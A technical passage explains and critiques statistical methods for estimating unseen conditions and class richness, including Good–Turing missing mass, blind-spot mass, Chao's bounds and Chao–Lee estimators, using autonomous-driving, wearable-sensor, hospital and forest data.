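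Colombi and colleagues extend this work to data in which one unit can contain many conditions. A single drive, for instance, may include rain, a tunnel and a tram. The developer records only whether each condition was present. Each condition's prevalence is the probability that a drive includes it, and the prevalences need not add up to 1. They seek an upper limit on the largest prevalence among the conditions that no drive included. With 100 listed conditions and 1,000 drives, the corrected rule of three gives a limit of 0.76%.

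That rule makes the same allowance for a condition present in half the drives as for one that never appeared. Colombi and colleagues replace K with a sum of weights, one for each condition, plus an allowance for sampling error. A condition's weight falls as its observed share of drives rises. With 1,000 drives, an absent condition has a weight of 1, and one present in half the drives has a weight of less than 0.01. Replacing K with the number of absent conditions would be invalid, because the same data determine which conditions are absent.

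Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful limit can depend on n and δ alone if the list of conditions is open-ended. Their limit for this case also uses the average number of conditions per unit, which can be estimated from the data. In simulations, their nominal 95% limits held in close to 100% of cases, so the limits are probably higher than necessary. Applied to genetic variants in tumours, the open-ended limit put the prevalence of every unseen variant below 5%, and the limit for breast cancer was close to 1%. Their model treats the conditions as independent. They acknowledge that this is false for genetic variants, and it would also be false for rain and wet roads.

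They also propose a stopping rule, which is to keep recording until the limit falls below a prevalence chosen in advance. A limit proved for a fixed n may not hold when the stopping point depends on the data, so their simulations support the rule better than their short argument does. In those simulations the rule kept the risk at the intended level, even after they added spurious rare categories to imitate laboratory errors. Rules based on estimated coverage sometimes stopped too early or required much more data. False radar detections could similarly add spurious rare categories to driving data.

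## How the definition of a condition changes the answer

The estimates and limits so far take the condition classes as given, but the developer has to choose them, and that choice can put the estimated missing mass anywhere from 0 to 1. If a car stores raw lidar scans and the developer treats each distinct scan as a class, every observation is a singleton because no two scans agree in every digit. Then f_1 = n, and the Good–Turing estimate is 1. If the developer instead puts everything into a single class called "driving", there are no singletons and the estimate is 0. Both estimates are accurate for their classes, since the next scan will almost certainly differ from all the earlier ones and the next observation will certainly be of driving. The missing mass depends on the classification as well as the dataset, so a figure such as 0.70% is meaningless without the classes used to compute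 it.

StreetWise provides a less extreme case. Celin also analysed the recordings with at most three vehicles per scene instead of six. This reduces the number of possible patterns from 2,510 to 299, of which the dataset contains 294, and the number of singletons from 163 to 5. He gives 23,412 observations for both versions, so the estimate falls from 0.70% to 0.02%, although the drivers, route and sensors are the same.

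Merging two classes cannot raise f_1, because any observation that is alone in the merged class was already alone in its old one. Merging cannot raise the true missing mass either. Any classification that splits Celin's patterns further would therefore give StreetWise an estimate of at least 0.70%.

### How factors multiply

Developers usually refine a classification by adding factors such as weather, road type or traffic. Each factor multiplies the number of possible classes by the number of values it can take. With three kinds of weather and two of light, Celin's 2,510 patterns become 15,060. Distinguishing cars from trucks has a larger effect, because each occupied cell can then hold either one. A pattern with six vehicles splits into 2⁶ = 64, and the original 2,510 patterns become 94,449, about four for every observation in the dataset.

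Increasing the number of possible classes does not necessarily raise the estimated missing mass. The StreetWise drivers drove only in dry weather and daylight, so adding weather and light to the classification would give every observation the same two extra labels. The number of singletons would stay at 163 and the estimate at 0.70%, but the dataset would contain 4.1% of the possible classes instead of 24.5%. Under either classification, the 0.70% applies to dry daytime driving, and no one could tell from the frequency counts that snow is absent. A factor raises the estimate only if it varies within the dataset, as the mix of cars and trucks presumably does.

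### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied the effect of refining the classes on data from wearable sensors and a hospital. They also set a stricter requirement than a single appearance, because a model may be unreliable in a condition that its training data contain only once or twice. For a threshold τ, the blind-spot mass is

B(τ) = the sum of p_i over all classes i that occur fewer than τ times.

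B(1) is the missing mass, and B(5) also includes the probability of every class that occurs one to four times.

The wearable data consist of short windows of motion readings, each labelled with an activity. One dataset, collected with an industry partner, has 1,674 windows of 12 activities, including walking, climbing stairs and falling. The other comes from PAMAP2, a public benchmark recorded with sensors on the hand, chest and ankle. Pal and colleagues used data from two of its subjects, which gave 1,533 five-second windows of 14 activities. They then refined the PAMAP2 classes, first by dividing the tilt of the chest sensor into six bins of 15 degrees, and then by dividing the energy of its rotation into three bins.

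| Classes defined by | Possible classes | Classes in the dataset | Average windows per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 14 | 14 | 110 |
| Activity and tilt | 84 | 44 | 35 |
| Activity, tilt and energy | 252 | 78 | 20 |

The blind-spot mass rose with each refinement, as the argument about merging implies.

To compare fields, Pal and colleagues divided the partner's windows even more finely, by tilt, energy and speed of rotation. They compared these with 275 hospital admissions from the public demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records, and classed each admission by the first four digits of the code for the patient's main diagnosis. At τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was 0.949 in both datasets. They take this as evidence that poor coverage of rare conditions is a general property of deployed machine learning, and that developers in other fields should expect similar curves.

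They also propose weighting each class by the harm an error would cause. In their example, with τ = 150, a forward fall has a weight of 1 and climbing stairs a weight of 0.6. Walking contributes nothing because its 307 occurrences exceed τ. Forward and backward falls each make up 7.3% of the windows, far more than they would in daily life. These percentages reflect the partner's collection plan, so a blind-spot mass calculated from them does not measure how much of a wrist-worn device's data in daily use will fall in the blind spot.

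### Plug-in and Good–Turing values

The paper presents B(τ) as a Good–Turing method and gives f_1/n as the estimate of B(1). Its methods section, however, states that all the blind-spot results use plug-in probabilities, meaning that each class gets its share of the observations, r/n. The plug-in value of B(τ) is then

the sum of r·f_r/n for r from 1 to τ − 1.

At τ = 1 this sum has no terms, so the result is zero for every dataset. Good–Turing estimation was invented to correct this defect.

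The Good–Turing form follows from the rule for classes seen r times, whose total probability is approximately (r + 1)f_(r+1)/n. Classes that occur fewer than τ times occur 0, 1, 2 and so on up to τ − 1 times. Adding the rule over these values gives

f_1/n + 2f_2/n + … + τ·f_τ/n,

which is the sum of r·f_r/n for r from 1 to τ. This is the plug-in sum with one more term, so the Good–Turing value at τ equals the plug-in value at τ + 1. For StreetWise, with f_1 = 163, f_2 = 77 and f_3 = 43, the values are:

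| τ | Plug-in B(τ) | Good–Turing B(τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.70% |
| 2 | 0.70% | 1.35% |
| 3 | 1.35% | 1.91% |

An analyst who has used plug-in values can therefore correct them by moving the curve one step along. In the hospital data, 0.949 corresponds to 261 of the 275 admissions. If these are the admissions whose code occurs at most four times, the other 14 belong to one or two codes, since three codes with at least five admissions each would need at least 15. At most one of these codes can occur exactly five times, so the Good–Turing value of B(5) is either 94.9% or 96.7%. The conclusion about the hospital data holds with either value. The correction matters most at small τ, and the plug-in estimate of the missing mass itself is zero.

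### Why both datasets gave 95%

The number of classes limits how large the plug-in value can be. If a dataset has K classes, those that occur at most four times contain at most 4K observations in total, so B(5) cannot exceed 4K/n. This limit is 4%, 11% and 20% for the three PAMAP2 classifications, and just under 3% for the partner's dataset when its 12 activities are the classes. The refined bins gave 94.9% for the same 1,674 windows, which requires at least 397 classes. The paper does not report how many bins it used for this comparison.

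The figure therefore depends almost entirely on the number of bins. With even finer bins, every window would be unique and the plug-in B(5) would be 100%. An analyst could also choose a resolution that gives 50% or 80%. The figure depends on the size of the dataset too. To appear five times on average, a diagnosis needs a probability of about 1.8% among 275 admissions, while a class of movement needs only 0.3% among 1,674 windows. The hospital's figure would fall if Pal and colleagues kept the same codes and added more admissions. Agreement to three decimal places is also less striking than it looks, because one more or one fewer admission in the rare codes changes the hospital value by 0.36 percentage points.

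The hospital result does contain some information about the world, because doctors and administrators devised the diagnosis codes for their own purposes, and nearly all of the 275 admissions shared their main diagnosis with at most three others at that level of detail. But the analysts chose to keep four digits, and broader groups of diagnoses would have given a lower figure. There is also no reason to expect the level of detail in hospital codes to match any particular bin width for wrist tilt. The two datasets show that fine classifications of small datasets leave most classes with few observations, but they do not show that 95% is a typical figure.

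A developer could avoid some of this arbitrariness by basing the bins on the system's behaviour. If a 15-degree change in tilt does not affect an activity classifier's accuracy, separate classes for it only inflate the blind-spot mass. If a 5-degree change causes errors, six bins are too few. Pal and colleagues similarly recommend processing the signals to remove irrelevant differences in orientation or walking pace before counting classes.

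### The accuracy ceiling

Pal and colleagues derive what they call a coverage-imposed ceiling on accuracy:

accuracy = (1 − B(τ)) × accuracy in supported classes + B(τ) × accuracy in blind classes,

where a class is supported if it occurs at least τ times and blind otherwise. Their proof is one application of the law of total probability. The equation would be just as true if one divided the observations into those made on Tuesdays and those made on other days. It sets no limit on accuracy, because both accuracies on the right can be 100%.

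Calculating a ceiling also requires an assumption about accuracy on the blind classes. If that accuracy is at most a, overall accuracy is at most 1 − B(τ) × (1 − a). With B(5) = 0.949 and random guessing among 12 activities, a is 1/12 and the ceiling is 13%. If a is 90%, the ceiling is 90.5%. The value of a depends on how well the model generalises from common classes to rare ones, which frequency counts don't measure. For example, a model trained on many windows of walking will probably recognise walking at a slightly unusual tilt. The paper reports that its ceiling falls as τ rises, but raising τ only moves classes from one group to the other and doesn't change the model's predictions.

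The 95% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that models can look accurate on test sets and still be unreliable across much of their range. If the test windows come from the same distribution as the training windows, about 95% of them also belong to blind classes. A model with 90% accuracy on such a test must be right on at least 89% of the blind windows overall. It could still fail badly in a few rare and dangerous classes, such as one kind of fall, and measuring accuracy separately for those classes would reveal more than the combined equation.

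### Classes chosen after seeing the data

Pal and colleagues set the boundaries of the PAMAP2 energy bins so that each bin contains a third of the windows. The data therefore determined the classes, but Good–Turing theory assumes that the classes are fixed.

*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses the closely related problem of estimating the missing mass within only one region of the possible observations. The natural estimate is the number of singletons in the region divided by n. If the analyst fixed the region before seeing the data, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for the ordinary estimator. But if a developer looks at the StreetWise results and then excludes the 163 singleton patterns as irrelevant, the remaining region contains no singletons and the estimate is zero. Every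 absent pattern is still in that region, so the missing mass there is still about 0.70%.

Feldman and colleagues prove that such an estimate can fail even when the share of observations inside the region accurately estimates the region's probability, but that the estimate remains accurate if the region can come only from a simple family. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. The family of regions "speed below v" has d = 1, and the mean squared error then grows only by a factor of about ln n. Dividing the windows into thirds by energy is probably as harmless, since moving one window hardly shifts the boundaries, but removing awkward patterns one by one is not.

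### Using distance instead of classes

Bins can separate similar measurements and group less similar ones. With boundaries every 15 degrees, tilts of 14.9 and 15.1 degrees fall in different bins, while tilts of 0.1 and 14.9 degrees fall in the same one. For measurements such as tilt, speed or braking force, a developer can instead count an observation as new if it is farther than a chosen distance r from every earlier one. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, defines the missing mass as the probability that the next observation is new in this sense.

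The direct counterpart of the Good–Turing estimator is the share of observations that lie farther than a chosen distance r from all the others. Suppose a dataset contains five braking manoeuvres with decelerations of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 2.9 and 5.0 m/s². With r = 0.5, the last two are isolated and the estimate is 2/5, or 40%. With r = 0.15 it is 60%, because 1.0 is also isolated, and with r = 2.5 it is zero. The developer therefore chooses r instead of bins. If each observation includes several measurements, such as distance and speed, the developer must also decide how many metres count as much as one metre per second.

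The distance r can have a practical meaning, however. One of Maurer's applications is a detector that raises an alarm whenever an observation lies farther than r from everything in the training data. The missing mass is then the detector's false alarm rate under normal conditions.

Maurer proved that, for any distribution and any distance, the estimator's bias is at most 1/n and its typical error is at most √(7/n), which is 1.7 percentage points for 23,412 observations. Closeness is harder to handle than class membership because A can be close to B, and B to C, while A and C are far apart. As a result, the simple inequality Maurer uses for a confidence limit is weak, allowing an error of 5.1 percentage points at the 95% level for the same n.

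He obtains a better upper limit from the order of the recording. Let T be the share of the last m observations that were new when they arrived, compared with everything before them. With 95% confidence, the missing mass after all n observations is at most

2T + 8.6/m.

If none of the last 11,706 observations (half of a dataset the size of StreetWise) had been new, the limit would be 0.07%. The result also applies to ordinary classes. This limit is looser than the hold-out limit of 3/m, but the developer can keep adding new conditions to the catalogue during the count.

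With high-dimensional data such as images, the missing mass itself can be unstable. Maurer considers observations spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in a space with very many dimensions, with a small probability that an observation falls exactly at the centre instead. Nearly all points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so with r = 1.2 each observation is farther than r from nearly all the others, and the missing mass is close to 1. The centre is only 1 away from every point on the sphere, so a single observation there reduces the missing mass to zero. The estimate falls too and remains accurate for each dataset, but a second recording of the same length may have a completely different missing mass.

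Feldman and colleagues extend the estimate beyond a single distance. The developer may give every possible observation its own neighbourhood, such as a tolerance of 2 metres for gaps in slow traffic and 10 metres on a highway. The mean squared error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the neighbourhoods are fixed in advance.

For continuous driving data, De Gelder and colleagues instead estimate the whole probability density of parameters such as those describing a braking manoeuvre, and use the expected squared error of that estimate to measure completeness. This method needs no threshold for what counts as new, but it does not give the probability of meeting something new. It also becomes unreliable with many parameters, unless one can treat some as independent.

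### Several conditions in one observation

Another way to keep the number of classes from multiplying is to record each factor as a separate feature, as Colombi and colleagues do. Ten features that are either present or absent would make 1,024 classes if combined, but they remain ten features when recorded separately.

*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that the familiar formula still works. If f_1 is the number of features that appear in exactly one of n drives, then f_1/n estimates the expected number of new features in the next drive. The leave-one-out argument applies again, because removing a drive removes exactly those features that only it contained. The result is an expected count rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1. Suppose the first of three drives has rain, a tram and roadworks, the second has rain and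 a tunnel, and the third has a tunnel, snow and a cyclist. Four features appear once, so the estimate is 4/3 new features in the next drive. To estimate the probability of at least one new feature, the developer can use the fraction of drives that contain a feature found in no other drive, which is 2/3 here.

The error depends on W, the average number of features per drive. Ayed and colleagues bound the mean squared error for n drives by roughly 2W/n, and no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With 1,000 drives and ten features per drive, the typical error is at most about 0.14 new features. Their proofs assume that features occur independently.

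If features are treated separately, a new combination of them doesn't count as a missing condition. A dataset may contain trams, rain and darkness but no tram on a wet night. If a camera fails only when wet rails reflect headlights, the feature model doesn't show this gap, whereas a combined classification shows it as an empty class.

### Labelling errors and false singletons

Even with well-chosen classes, the estimate becomes less accurate if software or people assign observations to the wrong ones. The estimate depends on the rarest classes, and errors such as false radar detections tend to produce rare classes.

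In a small dataset, one classification error can change the estimate substantially. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, asked a language model the same question about oil producers fifteen times and grouped the answers by meaning. Saudi Arabia appeared eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. The three answers that appeared only once, called singletons, give an estimated missing mass of 3/15, or 20%. Putting the two Iran answers in separate classes by mistake would make both of them singletons and raise the estimate to 5/15, or 33%. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose moving the estimate towards 50% when it relies heavily on singletons, but in their example this only raises it from 20.0% to 20.4%, much less than the one wrong label would.

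If the software gives one observation in a thousand a false class that appears nowhere else, f_1/n will not fall below about 0.1%, however long the recording continues. This is still a correct estimate of the chance that the next label is new, because the software will go on making mistakes. But it is too high as an estimate of the chance of a new situation on the road, and a target of one in a million would be unreachable.

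Biologists have the same problem when they identify microbes by their DNA, since a misread sequence looks like a new species. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao (2016) estimate the true number of singletons from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times (f_2, f_3 and f_4), which are less affected because the same error seldom happens twice. The method requires these three counts to be reliable. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* describes an application to insects. The researchers randomly removed the calculated surplus of singletons from each sample, but had to adapt the method because sparse data could give negative values.

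A rougher check needs only f_2 and f_3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected counts of genuine rare classes satisfy, to a close approximation,

f_1 ≥ (2f_2)²/(6f_3).

For StreetWise the right side is 154²/258, or about 92. If errors affected only the singletons, at least 92 of the 163 should be genuine, apart from random variation in f_2 and f_3, and the estimated missing mass would lie between 0.39% and 0.70%. A driving team can also check the recordings of its 163 singletons in a few hours.

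Deleting all singletons as suspected noise makes the Good–Turing estimate zero, which is worse than leaving the errors in. DADA2, a standard program for cleaning DNA data, removes singletons, whereas Deblur, another such program, keeps them. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* compares the two and recommends that researchers report which they used. Developers whose tracking software discards objects that appear only briefly should check whether it has also removed singletons.

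### Conditions that the labels cannot distinguish

Errors in the other direction are harder to notice, because they make rare conditions look common. Celin's software assigns each vehicle to the closest cell. On a four-lane road, it moves a vehicle from the leftmost lane to the adjacent one and counts the scene in a class for three-lane roads. It also ignores any vehicles beyond its maximum for a scene. In both cases, the software counts an arrangement that the dataset may contain only once as part of an ordinary class, so f_1 is lower than it should be.

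The most dangerous missing conditions are those that the sensors fail to detect. If the radar and lidar both miss a pedestrian in dark clothing, the software records an empty road, which is the most familiar class. More driving with the same sensors would only add to that class. To find such cases, the developer needs a second source of information, such as people who review video of randomly chosen observations from the common classes. If they check 1,000 independent observations and find no condition that the labels missed, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the share of such observations, provided the condition is visible on the video.

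## Estimating how many condition classes exist

Even when the classes are fixed and the labels are correct, frequency counts are much weaker evidence about the number of missing classes than about their total probability. Suppose a road had a billion further patterns with a combined probability of one in a million. A dataset the size of StreetWise, with 23,412 observations, would have a 98% chance of containing none of them, so it would probably look the same whether or not they existed. They would increase the missing mass by only one in a million but the richness by a billion. Celin's grid excludes this case because it allows only 2,510 patterns, but most classifications have no such limit.

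For the same reason, no rule can give a useful upper confidence limit on richness without a further assumption. If a rule's limit is correct in at least 95% of datasets, whatever the road, it must exceed a billion at least 95% of the time on the road with the extra patterns. Datasets from the ordinary road are almost indistinguishable from these, so the limit must exceed a billion nearly as often there. The same argument works for any number in place of a billion and any combined probability of the extra patterns, however small, so the limit on the ordinary road must be infinite in at least 95% of datasets.

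*Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) proved similar results for a model in which the expected count of each class is itself random. The number of classes in the dataset then carries a little information about the total, so the result for richness is slightly weaker. If each class has an even chance of appearing in the dataset, a valid 95% upper limit is infinite at least about 60% of the time. The paper also showed that pushing an estimator's bias towards zero makes its worst-case variance grow without limit. *On the Estimation of the Number of Classes in a Population* (Goodman, 1949) had found that no unbiased estimate exists without some prior knowledge of the population, and that even with it the unbiased estimate can be very unreasonable.

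A lower bound is possible because extra rare classes can only increase the total. Mao and Lindsay quote Good, who thought a lower bound was usually the best one could do.

### Chao's lower bound

In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound that requires only f_1 and f_2. By the Good–Turing rule, the absent classes have a total probability of about f_1/n. The singletons have a total probability of about 2f_2/n, or 2f_2/(n·f_1) each on average. Absent classes tend to be rarer than singletons. If their average probability is no higher than that of the singletons, their number must be at least

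(f_1/n) ÷ (2f_2/(n·f_1)) = f_1²/(2f_2).

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

[sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1)]² ≤ [sum of (1 − p_i)^n] × [sum of p_i²(1 − p_i)^(n−2)].

The sum on the left is E[f_1]/n. The first sum on the right is the expected number of absent classes, E[f_0], and the second is E[f_2] divided by the number of pairs of observations, n(n − 1)/2. Rearranging gives

E[f_0] ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × E[f_1]²/(2E[f_2]).

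The factor (n − 1)/n is practically 1 for a large dataset. Adding the classes in the dataset gives the estimate that ecologists call Chao1. For StreetWise it is

616 + 163²/(2 × 77) ≈ 789.

At least 173 patterns are therefore missing, apart from sampling error. This bound is close to the true number only if the missing patterns are about as probable as the singletons, here about one in 25,000 each. If many are much rarer, more than 173 are missing, and f_1 and f_2 do not show how many more.

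The formula fails when f_2 = 0, which is the case for the junction with ten observations. A common variant replaces f_1²/(2f_2) with f_1(f_1 − 1)/(2(f_2 + 1)), which gives an estimate of about one missing class for that junction.

Labelling errors affect this bound more than they affect the missing mass, because the bound depends on the square of f_1. Based on the counts f_2 and f_3, at least 92 of the 163 StreetWise singletons appear to be genuine. If the other 71 were radar errors, the dataset would contain 545 real patterns and the bound would be 600, below the number of patterns Celin counted.

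Using more frequency counts can raise the bound. Mao and Lindsay derived a series of lower bounds, starting with Chao's. Each successive bound is closer to the true number of classes but has a higher variance. They applied the series to 2,586 gene fragments from 1,825 genes, 1,434 of which had appeared only once. Chao's bound was about 5,900 genes, and the second bound was 7,392.

An assumption about the shape of the counts can also raise the minimum. *Nonparametric species richness estimation under convexity constraint* (2014) assumes that the numbers of species seen 0, 1, 2 and more times follow a convex curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. This means f_0 must exceed f_1 by at least as much as f_1 exceeds f_2. For StreetWise, that gives at least 249 missing patterns and a total of at least 865. Convexity alone does not set a maximum.

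### Correcting for unequal probabilities

In 1992, Chao and Lee tried to estimate the richness itself. They started from the sample coverage C, which is about 1 − f_1/n. If there are N equally probable classes and F of them are in the dataset, the coverage is F/N, so N = F/C. For StreetWise this gives 616/0.993 = 620, which is below even Chao's lower bound. The estimate is too low because the formula holds only for equally probable patterns. In StreetWise, a few hundred common patterns make the coverage high even though many rarer ones are missing.

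Chao and Lee therefore added a correction for unequal probabilities:

N ≈ F/C + (f_1/C) × γ².

Here γ is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the class probabilities divided by their mean. It is zero if all classes are equally probable. γ² equals N times the sum of the p_i², minus 1. The sum of the p_i² is the probability that two independent observations belong to the same class, so we can estimate it by the share of pairs in the dataset that belong to the same class. For StreetWise this share is about 1.3%.

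γ² depends on N, the number being estimated. The first version uses the equal-probability estimate of 620 for N. Celin obtained γ = 2.70 this way, which gave a richness estimate of 620 + 1,192 = 1,812. The second version recalculates γ with N = 1,812, which raises γ to 4.86 and the richness estimate to 4,494. A third round would give more than 10,000, and further rounds would increase the estimate without limit.

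A better value of γ would not solve the problem. Celin calculated γ = 5.75 from the full list of 2,510 patterns, but with this value the formula gives about 6,000 patterns, more than twice as many as the grid allows. The correction is an approximation that works when the probabilities are not too unequal, and on this road they are extremely unequal. In *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, Wu and Yang (2015) left the Chao–Lee estimates out of their graphs for simulated data in which a few classes were much more probable than the rest, because the estimates were so unstable.

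A class that occurs a thousand times has a large effect on γ but provides almost no information about classes that have not yet occurred. The third estimator Celin used, which he credits to Chao and Yang, therefore applies the Chao–Lee formula only to classes that occur at most κ times (usually 10), calculating coverage and γ from those classes alone. It then adds the number of more common classes to the result. The method was originally for estimating the number of bugs in software, where testers are likely to have found all the frequent ones.

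### The StreetWise test

Celin's grid provides an unusual chance to compare the estimates with a known number of possible classes. He ran the three estimators on scenes with at most three vehicles, where the dataset is nearly complete, and then on scenes with up to six. The table also gives Chao's lower bound, calculated from his counts:

| | Up to three vehicles | Up to six vehicles |
|---|---|---|
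| Patterns in the dataset | 294 | 616 |
| Chao's lower bound | 295 | 789 |
| Chao and Yang | 295 | 1,182 |
| Chao and Lee, first version | 306 | 1,812 |
| Chao and Lee, second version | 307 | 4,494 |
| Possible patterns | 299 | 2,510 |

The results for three vehicles look good, but the test was easy. Simply counting the patterns in the dataset would have given an answer off by five, while the two Chao–Lee estimates were off by seven and eight. With up to six vehicles, the estimates are far from one another and from 2,510. Since 2,510 is only a maximum, 1,182 or 1,812 could be closer to the number that exist.

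The variances Celin reports are too small to explain this disagreement. If the errors were normally distributed, the variances would give 95% intervals of about 1,174 to 1,190 for Chao and Yang, 1,787 to 1,837 for the first Chao–Lee version and 4,437 to 4,550 for the second. These intervals do not overlap, so at least two of them must be wrong. The variances measure how much an estimate would vary if the team repeated the recording, but leave out the error in the formula.

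The Chao–Yang figure also depends on κ. Celin used κ = 10 for three vehicles but κ = 150 for six, choosing the larger value to bring the result closer to the first Chao–Lee estimate. He notes that a smaller κ would have given a lower estimate. Any similarity between 1,182 and 1,812 is therefore partly due to that choice and is not independent confirmation.

A developer would not normally have the true number of classes, so Celin looked for signs that an estimate had settled. In the three-vehicle data, the frequency counts f_1, f_2 and f_3 fell towards zero as observations accumulated, the two Chao–Lee values of γ converged, and the variances shrank. In the six-vehicle data, all three counts were still rising, the values of γ were far apart, and the variance of the first Chao–Lee estimate was increasing, so he concluded that the team should keep recording.

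These checks can warn that an estimate is unreliable, but they can't confirm that it is right, because the billion patterns in the earlier example would not change the result of any check. If f_1 is still rising, a developer should not rely on any of the estimates.

Celin assumes noise-free data, random and identically distributed observations, and classes that do not change over time. The grid cannot change, but roadworks or a new lane could make new patterns possible, and the richness would then apply only to a particular period. Dependence between observations can also lower Chao's bound, because a rare pattern that lasts long enough for the software to record it twice moves from f_1 to f_2.

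Celin considers overestimating richness the safer error, since it makes the dataset look less complete and leads to more recording. Chao's bound tends to underestimate richness, so a developer can use the resulting completeness of 78% (616/789) only as an estimated maximum. Completeness on Celin's list is 24.5%.

### Tests in two mapped forests

Ecologists have more demanding tests than the three-vehicle scenes. Di Biase, Fattorini and Marcelli (2025), in *A design-based view of species richness estimation in environmental surveys*, used two forests in which the position and species of every tree are known. One is 50 hectares on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, with 221,758 trees of 302 species. The other is 35 hectares of Harvard Forest in Massachusetts, with 77,536 trees of 55 species. In computer simulations, they placed 10, 20 or 50 circular plots of 10-metre radius at random, recorded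 the species in each, and repeated this 10,000 times.

Their approach is design-based, meaning that the only randomness comes from where the plots fall. Most earlier simulations drew species independently from artificial sets of probabilities, whereas real trees of one species grow in clusters and some species tend to share a habitat. A plot also resembles a drive more than a single traffic scene, because it can contain many classes at once. Di Biase and colleagues therefore tested versions of the estimators that use the number of plots containing each species. The Chao–Lee version in the standard software, SPADE, sets common species aside with a cut-off of 10. The average errors, as percentages of the true richness, were:

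| | Panama, 10 plots | Panama, 50 plots | Harvard, 10 plots | Harvard, 50 plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species in the plots | −54 | −31 | −52 | −28 |
| Chao's lower bound | −39 | −21 | −29 | −17 |
| Chao–Lee type with cut-off | −38 | −22 | −30 | −21 |
| Chao–Lee type without cut-off | −28 | −9 | −16 | −6 |

Di Biase and colleagues call the negative bias of the standard estimators massive. Even with 50 plots, which they consider more work than most real surveys could do, the best estimator in SPADE was 14% too low on average. In Panama, the nominal 95% intervals for Chao's bound contained the true number in 2% of runs with 10 plots and 16% with 50, and those for the standard Chao–Lee type never did. A lower bound should be expected to underestimate, so the result for Chao's formula is mainly a warning against reading it as an estimate.

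The forest study attributes part of the Chao–Lee error to the cut-off and recommends the original formula without it. On StreetWise, however, dropping the cut-off gave estimates as high as 4,494. One likely reason is that a common tree species counts at most once per plot, no matter how many trees it has there, while a common traffic pattern may contribute hundreds of observations to γ. The version that works better for forests may therefore not work better for driving data.

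Their main remedy is to add information from outside the sample. Botanists often search for rare plants and list what they find. Di Biase and colleagues count the listed species, remove them from the plot data, and apply the Chao–Lee formula without a cut-off to the remaining species. The listed species don't need to be estimated because botanists already know they exist, and the formula works better on the remaining species because their probabilities are more similar. In the simulations, this reduced the average error to between −2% and +5% in Panama and between −8% and −4% at Harvard.

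Those simulations assumed an excellent list, containing all of the rarest 30% or so of species. Di Biase and colleagues stress that the method fails if the list misses the rarest species. They also applied it to four protected areas in Tuscany, where the true numbers are unknown. In Maremma Regional Park, 90 plots contained 608 plant species and the list had 846. Together they included 962 different species. The standard estimates were all lower than 962, so they must have been too low. The new estimate was 1,390, with a 95% interval from 966 to 1,814.

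A driving team could compile such a list from accident reports, traffic cameras and other recordings. Every condition on it must be known to occur in the area where the car will drive, so a list of everything engineers can imagine, such as Celin's 2,510 patterns, would not qualify. The list would improve the estimate of how many conditions exist, but it would not show how probable any of them is.

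### Assuming a minimum probability

Computer scientists and statisticians study the same problem as support-size estimation. They exclude the billion negligible classes by assuming that every existing class has a probability of at least 1/k, so there can be at most k classes. They then ask how many observations are needed to estimate the number of classes.

One method is to wait until nearly every class has appeared. In the worst case, this takes about k × ln(1/ε) observations to keep the error below a fraction ε of k. Valiant and Valiant showed in 2011 that fewer than k observations can be enough, and by 2013 they had reduced the number to the order of k/(ε² log k). Wu and Yang replaced 1/ε² with the much smaller log²(1/ε) and proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With fewer than roughly k/log k observations, no estimator is reliable for every distribution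 that satisfies the assumption.

Their estimator counts each common class as one and gives each rare class a weight that depends on how often it occurs. A class absent from the sample must get a weight of zero because nobody knows it exists, so the weights for the other rare classes must compensate on average. For a class of probability p, the average error is e^(−np) × P(p), where P is a polynomial that equals −1 at p = 0. P should stay close to zero for every probability that a real class might have. It can rise from −1 towards zero between p = 0 and p = 1/k, because the assumption rules out classes in that gap. Chebyshev polynomials are the best choice for keeping P small beyond the gap. As the assumed minimum falls, the gap narrows and the estimator needs more observations. *Regularized Weighted Chebyshev Approximations for Support Estimation* (2019) refines the choice of polynomial but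 keeps the same minimum.

For driving, suppose that every traffic pattern has a probability of at least one in a million, so that each would appear on average at least once in about 43 repeats of the StreetWise recording. Then k/ln k is about 72,000, so the recording's 23,412 observations are too few. To estimate the number of patterns to within 250 with 90% confidence, Wu and Yang's formula gives about two million observations, compared with about 8.3 million for counting the patterns that appear. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large k, so two million is a rough figure. The permitted error is a share of k, so an error of 10% would mean 100,000 patterns, far more than Celin's grid allows.

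The data can show that an assumed minimum probability is too high, but not that it is low enough, because classes with lower probabilities may not have appeared. For example, if all 2,510 patterns had a probability of at least 1/2,510, the StreetWise dataset should contain about two singletons at most, but it has 163.

Wu and Yang knew the minimum probability in some of their experiments. *Hamlet* has about 32,000 words, so each word that appears in the play has at least a 1 in 32,000 chance of being picked at random from the text. They did not know the minimum for Shakespeare's whole vocabulary, so they used one divided by the number of words in English. Published counts of English words range from 600,000 to a million, and their estimate of Shakespeare's vocabulary ranged from 63,148 to 73,460 words depending on the count used.

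Road conditions have no known minimum probability like the one that the length of *Hamlet* sets for its words. Estimating only the number of conditions with a probability above one in a million doesn't make the estimator valid, because rarer conditions still turn up in the recording. If there are very many of them, they can produce a large share of the singletons, which the estimator will treat as evidence of conditions above the threshold.

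However, if the developer can justify a minimum class probability, a limit on the missing mass also limits the number of absent classes, without any polynomials. When each class has a probability of at least 1/k, absent classes with a total probability of M can number at most k × M. For StreetWise, the 95% limit of 3.7% and a minimum of one in a million give at most 37,000 absent patterns. Halving the assumed minimum would double that limit, even with the same recording.

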